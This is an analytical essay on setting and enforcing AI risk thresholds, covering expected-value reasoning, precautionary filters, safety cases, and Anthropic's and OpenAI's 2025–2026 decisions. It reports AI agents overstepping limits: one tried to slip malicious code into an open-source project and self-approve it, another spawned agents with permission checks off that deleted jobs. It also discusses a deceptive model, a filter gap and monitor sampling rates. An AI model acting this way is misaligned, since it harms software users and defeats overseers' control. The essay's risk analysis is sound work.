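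However, the answer depends on which futures the analysts include. If the highest chance of the epidemic they consider is 1 in 5,000, wrongly funding the advice programme would lose at most 60 lives a year, compared with 75 for wrongly funding biosecurity. The advice programme then becomes the more robust choice. Analysts who distrust alarming estimates could get this result by leaving them out. The method is most useful if people on both sides of the dispute help to choose the range.

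### The argument over priorities

Public arguments about AI rarely contain such calculations. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and discuss "actual risks" instead, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes their position. An essay in Undark suggests being suspicious of extinction warnings because the companies that profit from AI are prominent among those giving them. It adds that calling attention to a hypothetical threat demands much less of these companies than repairing the damage their products already do.

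The best argument for putting present harms first is that the people harmed are real and a developer can see whether its remedy helps them. If an advice programme fails, someone will notice that the deaths continue, whereas a biosecurity programme could be useless for decades without anyone finding out. Companies may well prefer to talk about distant threats, but this is a weaker argument because their motives don't affect whether the threats are real. A promise to withhold a dangerous model could also cost a company more than a better complaints system.

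People who give priority to preventing catastrophe point out that we learn to manage most technologies through accidents, and that some accidents would be too large to learn from. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling for a worldwide effort to prevent AI from causing human extinction and comparing the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The title *Big bang, low bar* suggests that a larger possible harm can deserve attention at a lower probability. This is a good argument for investigating a threat, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend once the investigation ends in disagreement, as it has for epidemics.

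Others deny that there is a conflict. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that readers should generally disbelieve claims that one AI concern distracts from another. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that the two kinds of harm can be connected, because many smaller harms could gradually weaken a society until a shock brings it down. Some safeguards also help with both. If developers report incidents and give outside researchers access to their models, investigators can check whether the models make biased decisions and whether they help people make weapons.

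Reducing present harms conflicts with reducing future ones when a safeguard against one harm makes another harder to prevent. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can study the model more thoroughly, but nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. Staff time is also limited, so an engineer who spends the month testing virology questions can't spend it testing medical advice.

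### The distraction experiment

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each study, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

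Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five news headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later studies, how likely each harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

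Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. In every group of the third study, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

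The one sign of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after the correction. When Hoes and Gilardi looked for the effect again in the third study, they found a small rise of 0.11 points instead. Based on their reported figures, the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so the earlier fall was probably at least partly due to chance.

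The experiment is good evidence against the idea that alarming news makes people forget present harms. But the critics are mostly concerned about money, laws and officials' attention, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry. A legislature, for example, may pass only one AI bill in a session. Finding out whether concern about future risks diverts these resources from present harms would require studying budgets and legislative agendas. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is sensible advice but goes beyond what the experiment measured.

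Attention to a harm also doesn't guarantee progress in reducing it. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that bias and discrimination keep appearing in real systems, although people have discussed and recorded them for years.

### Thresholds for toxic content and discrimination

Giving present harms their own thresholds is one way to make sure they get more than discussion. Most companies' frameworks reserve thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley began with a similar list, but after workshops with outside experts they added harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination. They warn that focusing narrowly on advanced and "at times futuristic" abilities could lead developers to neglect the hazards of current models.

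| Harm | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Toxic content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | The model complies with requests for illegal content, or there is a strong link between its output and large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | The model's bias exceeds accepted industry standards on fairness measures and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
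| Economic disruption | AI systems displace many jobs without adequate remedies, leaving large groups in poverty with no means to subsist |

A tester can see whether a model has produced an illegal image, so the threshold for toxic content could be set at a single failure. Almost no model would pass, because users can still sometimes get past safeguards by rephrasing a request. A tolerable failure rate would be more practical, but even a low rate can mean a large number of victims. If 500 million people use a service each week, one in a thousand of them asks once for illegal content, and the model complies with one in a thousand of those requests, it produces 500 illegal items a week.

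Raman and colleagues suggest regular audits for discrimination that compare outcomes between groups. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicates little disparity. American regulators adopted a similar rule of thumb for hiring in 1978. For example, if a hiring model shortlists 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8, which just passes.

Raman and colleagues add that the ratio is meaningful only if auditors also check combinations of groups. Suppose the model shortlists 60% of older men, 40% of younger men, 20% of older women and 60% of younger women, with equal numbers in each group. The ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's is 0.8, and so is the ratio of older applicants' rate to younger applicants'. The model passes both checks, although older women are only a third as likely as older men to be shortlisted.

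The reference to "industry standards" is a weakness, because companies could meet the threshold by agreeing on a low standard. Developers also can't fully test for discrimination before release, since much of it depends on what an employer or bank does with the model. Tests can miss harmful advice too. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which models trained to sound warmer made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on standard tests. Present harms are easier to count than future ones, but often they can be counted only after they have happened.

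### Rights and the risk scale

A more basic objection is that some wrongs shouldn't be weighed as risks. Suppose a developer could prevent five expected epidemic deaths a year by refusing biology questions from everyone of certain nationalities. Thousands of honest researchers would lose a useful tool. An analyst might weigh their inconvenience against the deaths and conclude that the policy is justified. Many people would still call it wrong because it treats people as suspects based on their nationality. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" that individuals hold against this kind of calculation.

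The objection explains why a ratio of 0.8 can seem like the wrong kind of answer. If a model rejects an applicant because of her sex, she has a complaint even if the overall figures are acceptable, and larger benefits to other people don't remove it. Lives and rights also have no common unit, so any figure for how many unfair loan refusals equal one death depends on a moral judgement that the figure doesn't show.

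But the objection would forbid almost everything if taken to its limit. Every widely used model has some chance of violating someone's rights, just as every police force has some chance of arresting an innocent person. The victims of an epidemic also have a right to life, so appealing to rights doesn't settle which programme to fund.

A workable compromise is to set red lines for deliberate actions and risk limits for harms that may occur despite precautions. A developer can be certain of keeping a promise never to sort users by nationality. Because it can't guarantee that its model will never give a biased answer, it can instead set a limit on such answers, look for violations and compensate the people it harms. European lawmakers drew red lines of this kind in the AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring.

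### A separate limit for each kind of harm

If a developer sets a separate limit for each harm, it doesn't have to put discrimination, bad advice and epidemics on a single scale. It also can't excuse a dangerous model because the model is fair. Suppose it sets limits of 250 deaths a year from bad advice and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic. If the estimates are 200 to 400 deaths and a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the model could be within both limits or over both.

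Better records would soon show whether the developer is within the limit for bad advice but not whether it is within the limit for the epidemic, so in practice an inspector might enforce only the limit on the harm that is easy to count. If the inspector requires the whole range of estimates for the epidemic to be below the limit, the developer has to lower the top estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, either with safeguards or with evidence that the estimate is too high.

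Setting separate limits still involves comparing the harms. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a million deaths is 100 expected deaths a year, so this developer tolerates two and a half times as many deaths from bad advice as from an epidemic. It may have good reasons, since an epidemic would also overwhelm hospitals, but it should state them. A developer that exceeds both limits and can afford only one programme also can't use the limits to decide where to start, and has to return to expected value or a robust plan.

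Economists sometimes use a more flexible version called a safe minimum standard, which Legal Planet also lists. It requires a government to keep a harm below a fixed level unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably high. This prevents the government from relaxing the limit for small gains, though someone has to decide what cost is unacceptable.

### Paying for information before an irreversible step

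A developer can sometimes avoid choosing between disputed estimates by spending time and money to improve them. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision can't be undone and better information may arrive. For AI, the clearest case is publishing a model's weights, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

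Suppose that publishing a model's weights would save 600 lives a year by improving medical care, but would also create a risk of an epidemic that kills one million people. The yearly chance of that epidemic is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is 505 deaths a year, so publishing would save an expected 95 lives a year on balance. By expected value, the developer should publish at once.

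Suppose that a one-year study would show which probability is correct. If the low one is correct, publishing the weights saves 590 lives a year. If the high one is correct, publishing them would cause 400 more deaths a year, so the developer doesn't release the model. On average, deciding after the study saves 295 lives a year.

| Plan | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 950 |
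| Study for a year, then decide | 2,655 |
| Offer the model on the developer's own servers during the study, then decide | 2,750 |

The last plan is the best, assuming that withdrawing the model ends the risk, because the developer gets the benefits of the first year and can still withdraw the model if the study goes badly. This is a strong argument for releasing models in stages, even for someone who thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harm.

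The same study would be much less useful for choosing between the two programmes. If bad advice kills 300 people a year and both epidemic probabilities are equally likely, the developer should fund biosecurity. Knowing the true probability would save only about 28 more lives a year on average, and the developer can move the money later. Research budgets should therefore go first to questions that affect irreversible decisions.

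Waiting has drawbacks too. In the example, delaying any release by a year leads to 590 more deaths if the model turns out to be the safer kind. Sunstein points out that delaying regulation can also lead to deaths, and that the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also makes it hard to calculate how much will be lost by waiting. A competitor may also publish a similar model in the meantime, and the developer would then have given up the benefits without preventing the risk.

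The study also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. If it gives the right answer 70% of the time, waiting saves about 1,320 lives over ten years, still more than publishing at once would. At 60% accuracy, waiting saves only about 870, fewer than publishing now. The laboratory trial of novices had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of their success, so a developer that pauses for such a trial may learn too little to justify the delay. Before pausing, the developer should work out which results would change its decision and how likely the study is to produce them.

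## Deciding when a threshold may or may not have been crossed

When a model may or may not have crossed a threshold, the developer can test it further, act as if it has crossed, release it in stages, require a safety case, or hold it back. Any of these can turn out to be a mistake. They differ in the consequences of that mistake and in who has to prove their point before anything changes.

| Option | Cost if the model is safe | Cost if the model is dangerous | Who carries the burden of proof |
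|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the threshold as crossed | Money for safeguards; honest users blocked | Whatever harm the safeguards fail to stop | Anyone who wants to remove the safeguards |
| Test further | Staff time, and lost benefits if release waits | Harm in the meantime if people already use the model | The developer if release waits; its critics if it doesn't |
| Release in stages | Most people get the benefits later | Harm by early users, or by people who get in without permission | The developer, before each wider stage |
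| Require a safety case | Months of expert work | Release on the strength of a persuasive but mistaken argument | The developer |
| Hold the model back | All the benefits of release | Risks from theft and from use inside the company | The developer, for as long as it wants to release |

### How sure a developer needs to be

A cheap precaution makes sense on much weaker evidence than an expensive one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model past the threshold would create a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people, and a model below it would create none. A filter that stops 90% of attacks costs $20 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest users. If the model is past the threshold, the filter prevents 90 expected deaths a year, worth $900 million if each life is valued at $10 million. The developer should install the filter if the chance that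 the model has crossed the threshold is above about 2% ($20 million divided by $900 million).

Withholding the model requires far stronger evidence. If release would bring benefits of $600 million a year, withholding is better than an unfiltered release only when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 60%. Once the filter is in place, withholding would prevent ten more expected deaths, a benefit valued at $100 million, so it would cost too much even if the developer were certain that the model had crossed the threshold.

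Using a risk tolerance leads to a similar answer. If the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic per year, an unfiltered release is acceptable only if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is no more than 10%. With the filter, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1 in 100,000 even if the model has crossed, so the developer can meet the limit without determining whether it has. This depends on the filter working as well as the developer thinks.

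### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards that it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold that required them, though it had not established this. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required its evaluators to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so an unclear result counted against the model.

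The safeguards included filters for dangerous biology content, rewards for outsiders who found ways around them, and controls against theft of the model's weights. They inconvenienced some researchers, but without them, a great many people could have died if the model was dangerous. The later laboratory trial of novices suggests that the safeguards may not have been necessary that year, but nobody had that result in May.

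Anthropic took a similar approach to Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. According to gentic.news, it concluded that the model met its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and it applied protections for both. The same article argues that gaps in measurement bias these judgements towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would help. The bias arises when a company needs positive evidence to declare a crossing, because weak tests seldom provide it.

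How cautious it is to treat a threshold as crossed depends on what the company must then do. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of request. For the whole industry, it recommends stricter security, roughly at a level that RAND designed to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that the ASL-3 protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and that Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet keep such attackers out. Anthropic can therefore treat its model as having crossed the threshold without meeting the standard it recommends for models that have.

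### The gap in the biological safeguards

From their start in May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not apply to workers at outside firms who rate and correct its models' answers. All of this traffic carried a flag for internal use, which turned the filters off. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that hired them, had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The flag also turned off the log of what the filters would have caught, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as a more serious disclosure than the change in the misalignment rating, which got most of the attention.

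Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding authorised attempts to break the safeguards, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argued that getting serious help with a weapon takes repeated use over weeks. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, which weakens this argument. The search is better evidence, though it could not cover transcripts Anthropic hadn't kept.

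The case for a precautionary filter is that, if it works, nobody needs to know whether the model is dangerous. But a filter can't stop attacks that go around it, even if it stops 90% of those it screens. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is right to worry most about similar gaps that it hasn't found. A simple check would be to test every route daily with a harmless request that should trigger the filter. Over eleven months, that would have given Anthropic more than 300 chances to notice the gap.

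### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in the same August report, largely because of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July. The institute removed the models' usual safeguards, gave them internet access and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets online. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

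Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the report. According to Benzinga, the company said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the more conservative rating because of the uncertainty. That is a sensible response to doubt, since a worse rating does the company little harm and lets readers see that the evidence has weakened. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could not have chosen "very low" anyway, because it had also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would lean towards "medium".

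Anthropic's case for a low rating relies partly on its monitors detecting a model that misbehaves. According to the same blog post, the cyber incidents behind the change all occurred in a type of traffic that the monitors sampled at a rate of 0.2%. If the monitors sample each exchange independently, they have about a 10% chance of sampling at least one exchange from a 50-exchange incident.

The rating words don't appear to have defined meanings. Anthropic's report defines terms such as "known", "severe" and "pervasive" misalignment. But Mowshowitz, who went through the report section by section, doesn't think it strictly defines "very low" as opposed to "low" or "medium", and he calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

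This vagueness can hide both changes in risk and reporting errors. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models, so the risk had already risen without a change in the label. In June, Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, because the summary listed the alignment risk as "low" and a later section listed it as "very low". The discrepancy would have been easier to notice if one page had put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000.

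Anthropic gave numbers for one danger, the development of novel biological weapons by well-resourced groups. Mowshowitz reports that it put the chance that a given group attempts this at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for one group. Ten such groups would give between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the range he quotes for the overall risk.

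Anthropic rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. The top of the range is 0.2% a year, about 200,000 times the borrowed limit for an epidemic with a million deaths, and the event would be worse than COVID-19. Part of that chance would exist without AI. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too small, especially the last one, given how often laboratories have had accidents. He could say which steps he disputed only because Anthropic published them along with the rating.

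In the August report, Anthropic also judged that its models had not yet met its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. METR published the review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

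If METR is right, the warning may have come almost four months late. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold requires outside review of any risk report with important redactions, and it can activate commitments about how Anthropic behaves towards competitors. An early warning is most useful if the company is willing to declare it on a balance of probabilities, because waiting for proof uses up the time the warning was supposed to provide.

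### Releasing in stages and holding back

With Mythos 5, Anthropic combined staged release with stronger safeguards. After tests showed a large advance in hacking ability, Anthropic offered the model only to invited organisations under Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. The public got Fable 5, which has the same weights but blocks more kinds of request. These restrictions would have denied ordinary users some useful answers if the model had been harmless, but since it could find serious security flaws, the delay gave defenders time to repair them first.

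Unauthorized people can still gain access to a restricted model. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no sign that anyone had taken the weights.

Anthropic went further with Model 2, which it uses internally and doesn't plan to release. It tried the model in parts of the company with better controls before using it more widely. Keeping a model inside a company removes most of the risk that the public will misuse it, but does much less to reduce the risks from theft, sabotage by the model or faster AI research. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

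Another incident in the August report illustrates the risk of internal use. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

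In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

The burden of proof was on showing that the model was safe enough to release. If the rule had been to release it unless someone could show that its deceptions would cause serious harm, OpenAI would probably have gone ahead, because nobody can show that in advance. The delay was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. A company gives up less by withholding a model when a better one is weeks away, so withholding one model is weak evidence of what the company would do if the problem persisted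 in its successors.

### Safety cases in practice

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A safety case suits ambiguous evidence because the developer can combine several incomplete results in one argument and must explain why the remaining doubts are acceptable.

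*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might, on their own, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the safety case took six months and information from hundreds of people. The resulting 60-page report examined nine routes to catastrophe. It came out in late October, about five months after the release of Opus 4, too late to determine whether that model would be released. With new models every few months, a developer that wants a safety case before each release has to reuse most of the argument from the previous one, or release models less often.

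Bowman also found that the usual way of building such a case didn't fit current models. A developer can argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, that it isn't inclined to cause any, or that controls would stop it. Without monitoring, the models could already do "a lot of quite scary things", so no single argument was enough and the developer needed to combine them.

Combining arguments helps much less if they share an assumption. Suppose a safety case contains three independent arguments, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If all three also assume that the model can't hide its behaviour, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all three fail rises to at least 5%. Anthropic's August safety case has this structure, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the case's other claims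 would fail if the models could act covertly.

A company can also require a safety case without first deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling out a crossing had become "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a good way to handle ambiguity because a doubtful result leads to more scrutiny instead of an argument about definitions.

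Employees of the company that wants to release a model write its safety case, so they may find the case's weak points later than a critic would. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their check of the August argument as relatively lightweight, since they had only the company's internal report to work from.

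### The argument that others pose the same risk

Even a developer that thinks its model is too dangerous may argue that it should go ahead because its competitors will. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its unconditional promise on absolute risk in February 2026. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. It says the situation it fears has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

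The argument holds under some conditions. Suppose a careful developer's model creates a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic, and that if everyone who would misuse it switched to a careless competitor's model, the chance would be 5 in 100,000. If the careful developer withdraws its model and all of these people switch, the total risk rises by 4 in 100,000. Withdrawal lowers the risk only if fewer than one in five switch. If the competitor is equally careful, withdrawal never raises the risk, and lowers it if even a few would-be attackers give up.

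A company's appeal to competitors to justify its decision is weaker for harms that don't depend on a user's choice of model. Suppose five developers each run a 1-in-1,000 chance that their own systems escape control. If one stops, the total risk falls by about a fifth, provided the others don't speed up. A company that makes this appeal therefore needs to say which risk it means.

Anthropic's policy has some protection against abuse of this argument. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each risk report. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must also approve it. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on such a comparison, it must explain how its competitors' models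 and safeguards compare with its own, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what the benefits are. It must also describe what it has done to alert the public and promote regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution to risk is small.

These requirements are useful because they make it harder for an executive to use the argument quietly. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is "high" and whether the comparison played a "major" role, and it has not quantified either.

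The policy also commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safeguards before going ahead. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

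Both commitments to delay place the burden of proof on the case for delaying. Suppose there are five competitors and Anthropic is 80% sure that each is careful. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all five are careful is about 33%, so Anthropic would not have to wait even though most of its competitors are probably careful. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances, but it is not obliged to.

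OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a narrower clause since April 2025, which lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause requires a release by another developer, which outsiders can verify more easily than a forecast about what competitors might do.

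### How small steps add up

A series of increases in risk can be dangerous even if each one looks small. Suppose each new model raises the industry's total risk by 10%, and every developer considers that acceptable. If five developers each release four models a year, the total risk would be 6.7 times higher after one year and 45 times higher after two. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 would then have become about 1 in 2,200. Staying safer than the least careful competitor doesn't prevent this, because that competitor can become more careless.

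Developers also help create the competition they cite. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its work speeds up development elsewhere. Competitors train their models on Claude's answers and use Claude in their own research, Anthropic's ideas spread, and its commercial success attracts investment. A calculation that treats other companies' progress as fixed leaves out this effect. If a competitor would have reached the same point a year later without the developer's work, the developer should count at least part of the risk from that competitor's model as its own.

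Many critics reject the comparison altogether. The day before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter, that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Mowshowitz (2026) is more sympathetic to the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* but makes the related point that a developer can be the best available and still not be good enough. An absolute limit is meant to catch that case.

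Limiting the total increase would answer part of the objection while keeping the valid part of Anthropic's argument. Developers could add up every increase since a fixed date and be required to get an outside body's approval once the total reached a set amount. Small steps would be easy to justify at first but become harder to justify as the total grew.

### Signs of a bad decision

Rewriting a threshold just as a company's models reach it is a bad sign. Anthropic's log of policy changes includes several revisions that deserve scrutiny for this reason. In October 2024, the company turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" for further testing, because it no longer thought those abilities required stronger safeguards. In 2026, it revised its threshold for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for novel weapons in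 May.

The July revision took effect one week before Anthropic assessed its models for the August report. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at that pace. AI would have doubled the speed of research, but under the July wording the model would not have crossed the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic uses this wording because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not evidence of that. The reason is fair, but a company that has found its threshold "difficult to operationalize" can always find another reason to change it.

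Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants them to need much better reasons for relaxing a rule when a decision is pending, and to accept some disadvantage from keeping a commitment they now think is mistaken. A company could make its changes easier to trust by reporting results under both the old and the new wording for the next few models. If the two versions lead to different decisions, readers can judge whether the company was correcting a mistake or making an excuse.

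Undefined ratings are a warning sign because a company can move a model between two vague categories without contradicting itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this by tying its terms to probabilities, so that "very unlikely" means a chance of no more than 10%. An AI company could define "low" risk as a yearly chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 that a specified harm occurs. That range is wide, but an estimate of 1 in 500 would be too high to count as "low".

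Companies should also give figures for the benefits they use to justify a risk. Anthropic promises to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In August it concluded that they did, citing among other things the example it sets for other companies, its support for legislation and its safety research. These may be valuable, but it is hard to tell how much risk they could outweigh. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is more concrete. It reports that people using Claude have found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its Ebola updates in under an hour instead of up to a day.

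Such counts still can't be weighed against the chance of an epidemic until someone converts them into an estimate of lives or money saved. They also describe what existing models have done, whereas a release decision needs an estimate of what the next model would add.

A company that measures its model's risks relative to competitors' models must measure its benefits the same way, because if an attacker could use another developer's model, a health agency could too. Suppose a model would save 600 lives a year and cause 100 expected deaths, and that without it people would use a competitor's model that saves 550 and causes 90. The model saves six lives for each death in absolute terms (600 to 100) and five in marginal terms (50 to 10). A company that compared its absolute benefits with its marginal risks could claim 60 lives saved for each death (600 to 10).

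## Who sets the tolerance and who checks it

Two people can agree that a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a terrible epidemic and still disagree about releasing it. One may care more about the medical research it would speed up, while the other thinks nobody should run such a risk with strangers' lives. Better tests could change the estimate, but they couldn't show who is right. Choosing an acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, and AI expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to make it for everyone else.

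### Companies, regulators, legislatures and the public

At present, AI companies mostly set the tolerance themselves. They know their models best, see the test results first and can replace an outdated test within days, much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

Companies also have a financial reason to accept too much risk, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion would earn $500 million a year from a model with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, twice what the company earns. But the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million a year, even if the epidemic would bankrupt it. Shareholders therefore gain from the release, and even honest executives would choose it if they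 put shareholders first.

Regulators employ specialists, can apply one limit to every competitor, and don't profit from a release. They can also set limits openly, as Britain did for nuclear power. Frank Layfield, who led the long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that people could discuss them. HSE did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992. But regulators are unelected, and they may grow close to the companies they supervise.

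Legislatures have the best claim to trade some people's safety against other people's gains, because voters can remove them. But they seldom set numerical limits. Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear hazards and left regulators to decide what was adequate. In 1958 it did set an exact limit, banning any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the ban covered ever smaller risks, and in 1996 Congress replaced it for pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. A law that allowed no AI assistance with weapons could cause the same problem if testers get better at detecting small amounts of help.

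The public would bear the risk, but surveys have not produced a usable number for how much it would accept, and elections are even less precise. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That gives the new Congress a reason to act, but a vote against a local data centre doesn't show what the voter thinks about epidemics. About 96% of the people an epidemic could reach live outside the United States, so even a perfectly representative Congress couldn't consent on their behalf.

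These arguments favour splitting the work. Elected politicians can choose the order of magnitude of the tolerated risk after a public debate, a regulator can turn it into thresholds and update them, and companies can supply risk estimates for others to check.

### What 166 experts favoured

Respondents to the largest survey on this question also favoured shared control. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a joint project by the OECD, Oxford researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, of whom 166 took part. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's own network of AI policy experts, and the rest to AI researchers at universities, research groups and companies. Academia, government, business and civil society each supplied between a fifth and about a quarter of the respondents who gave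 their details. Nearly a third lived in the United States.

The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
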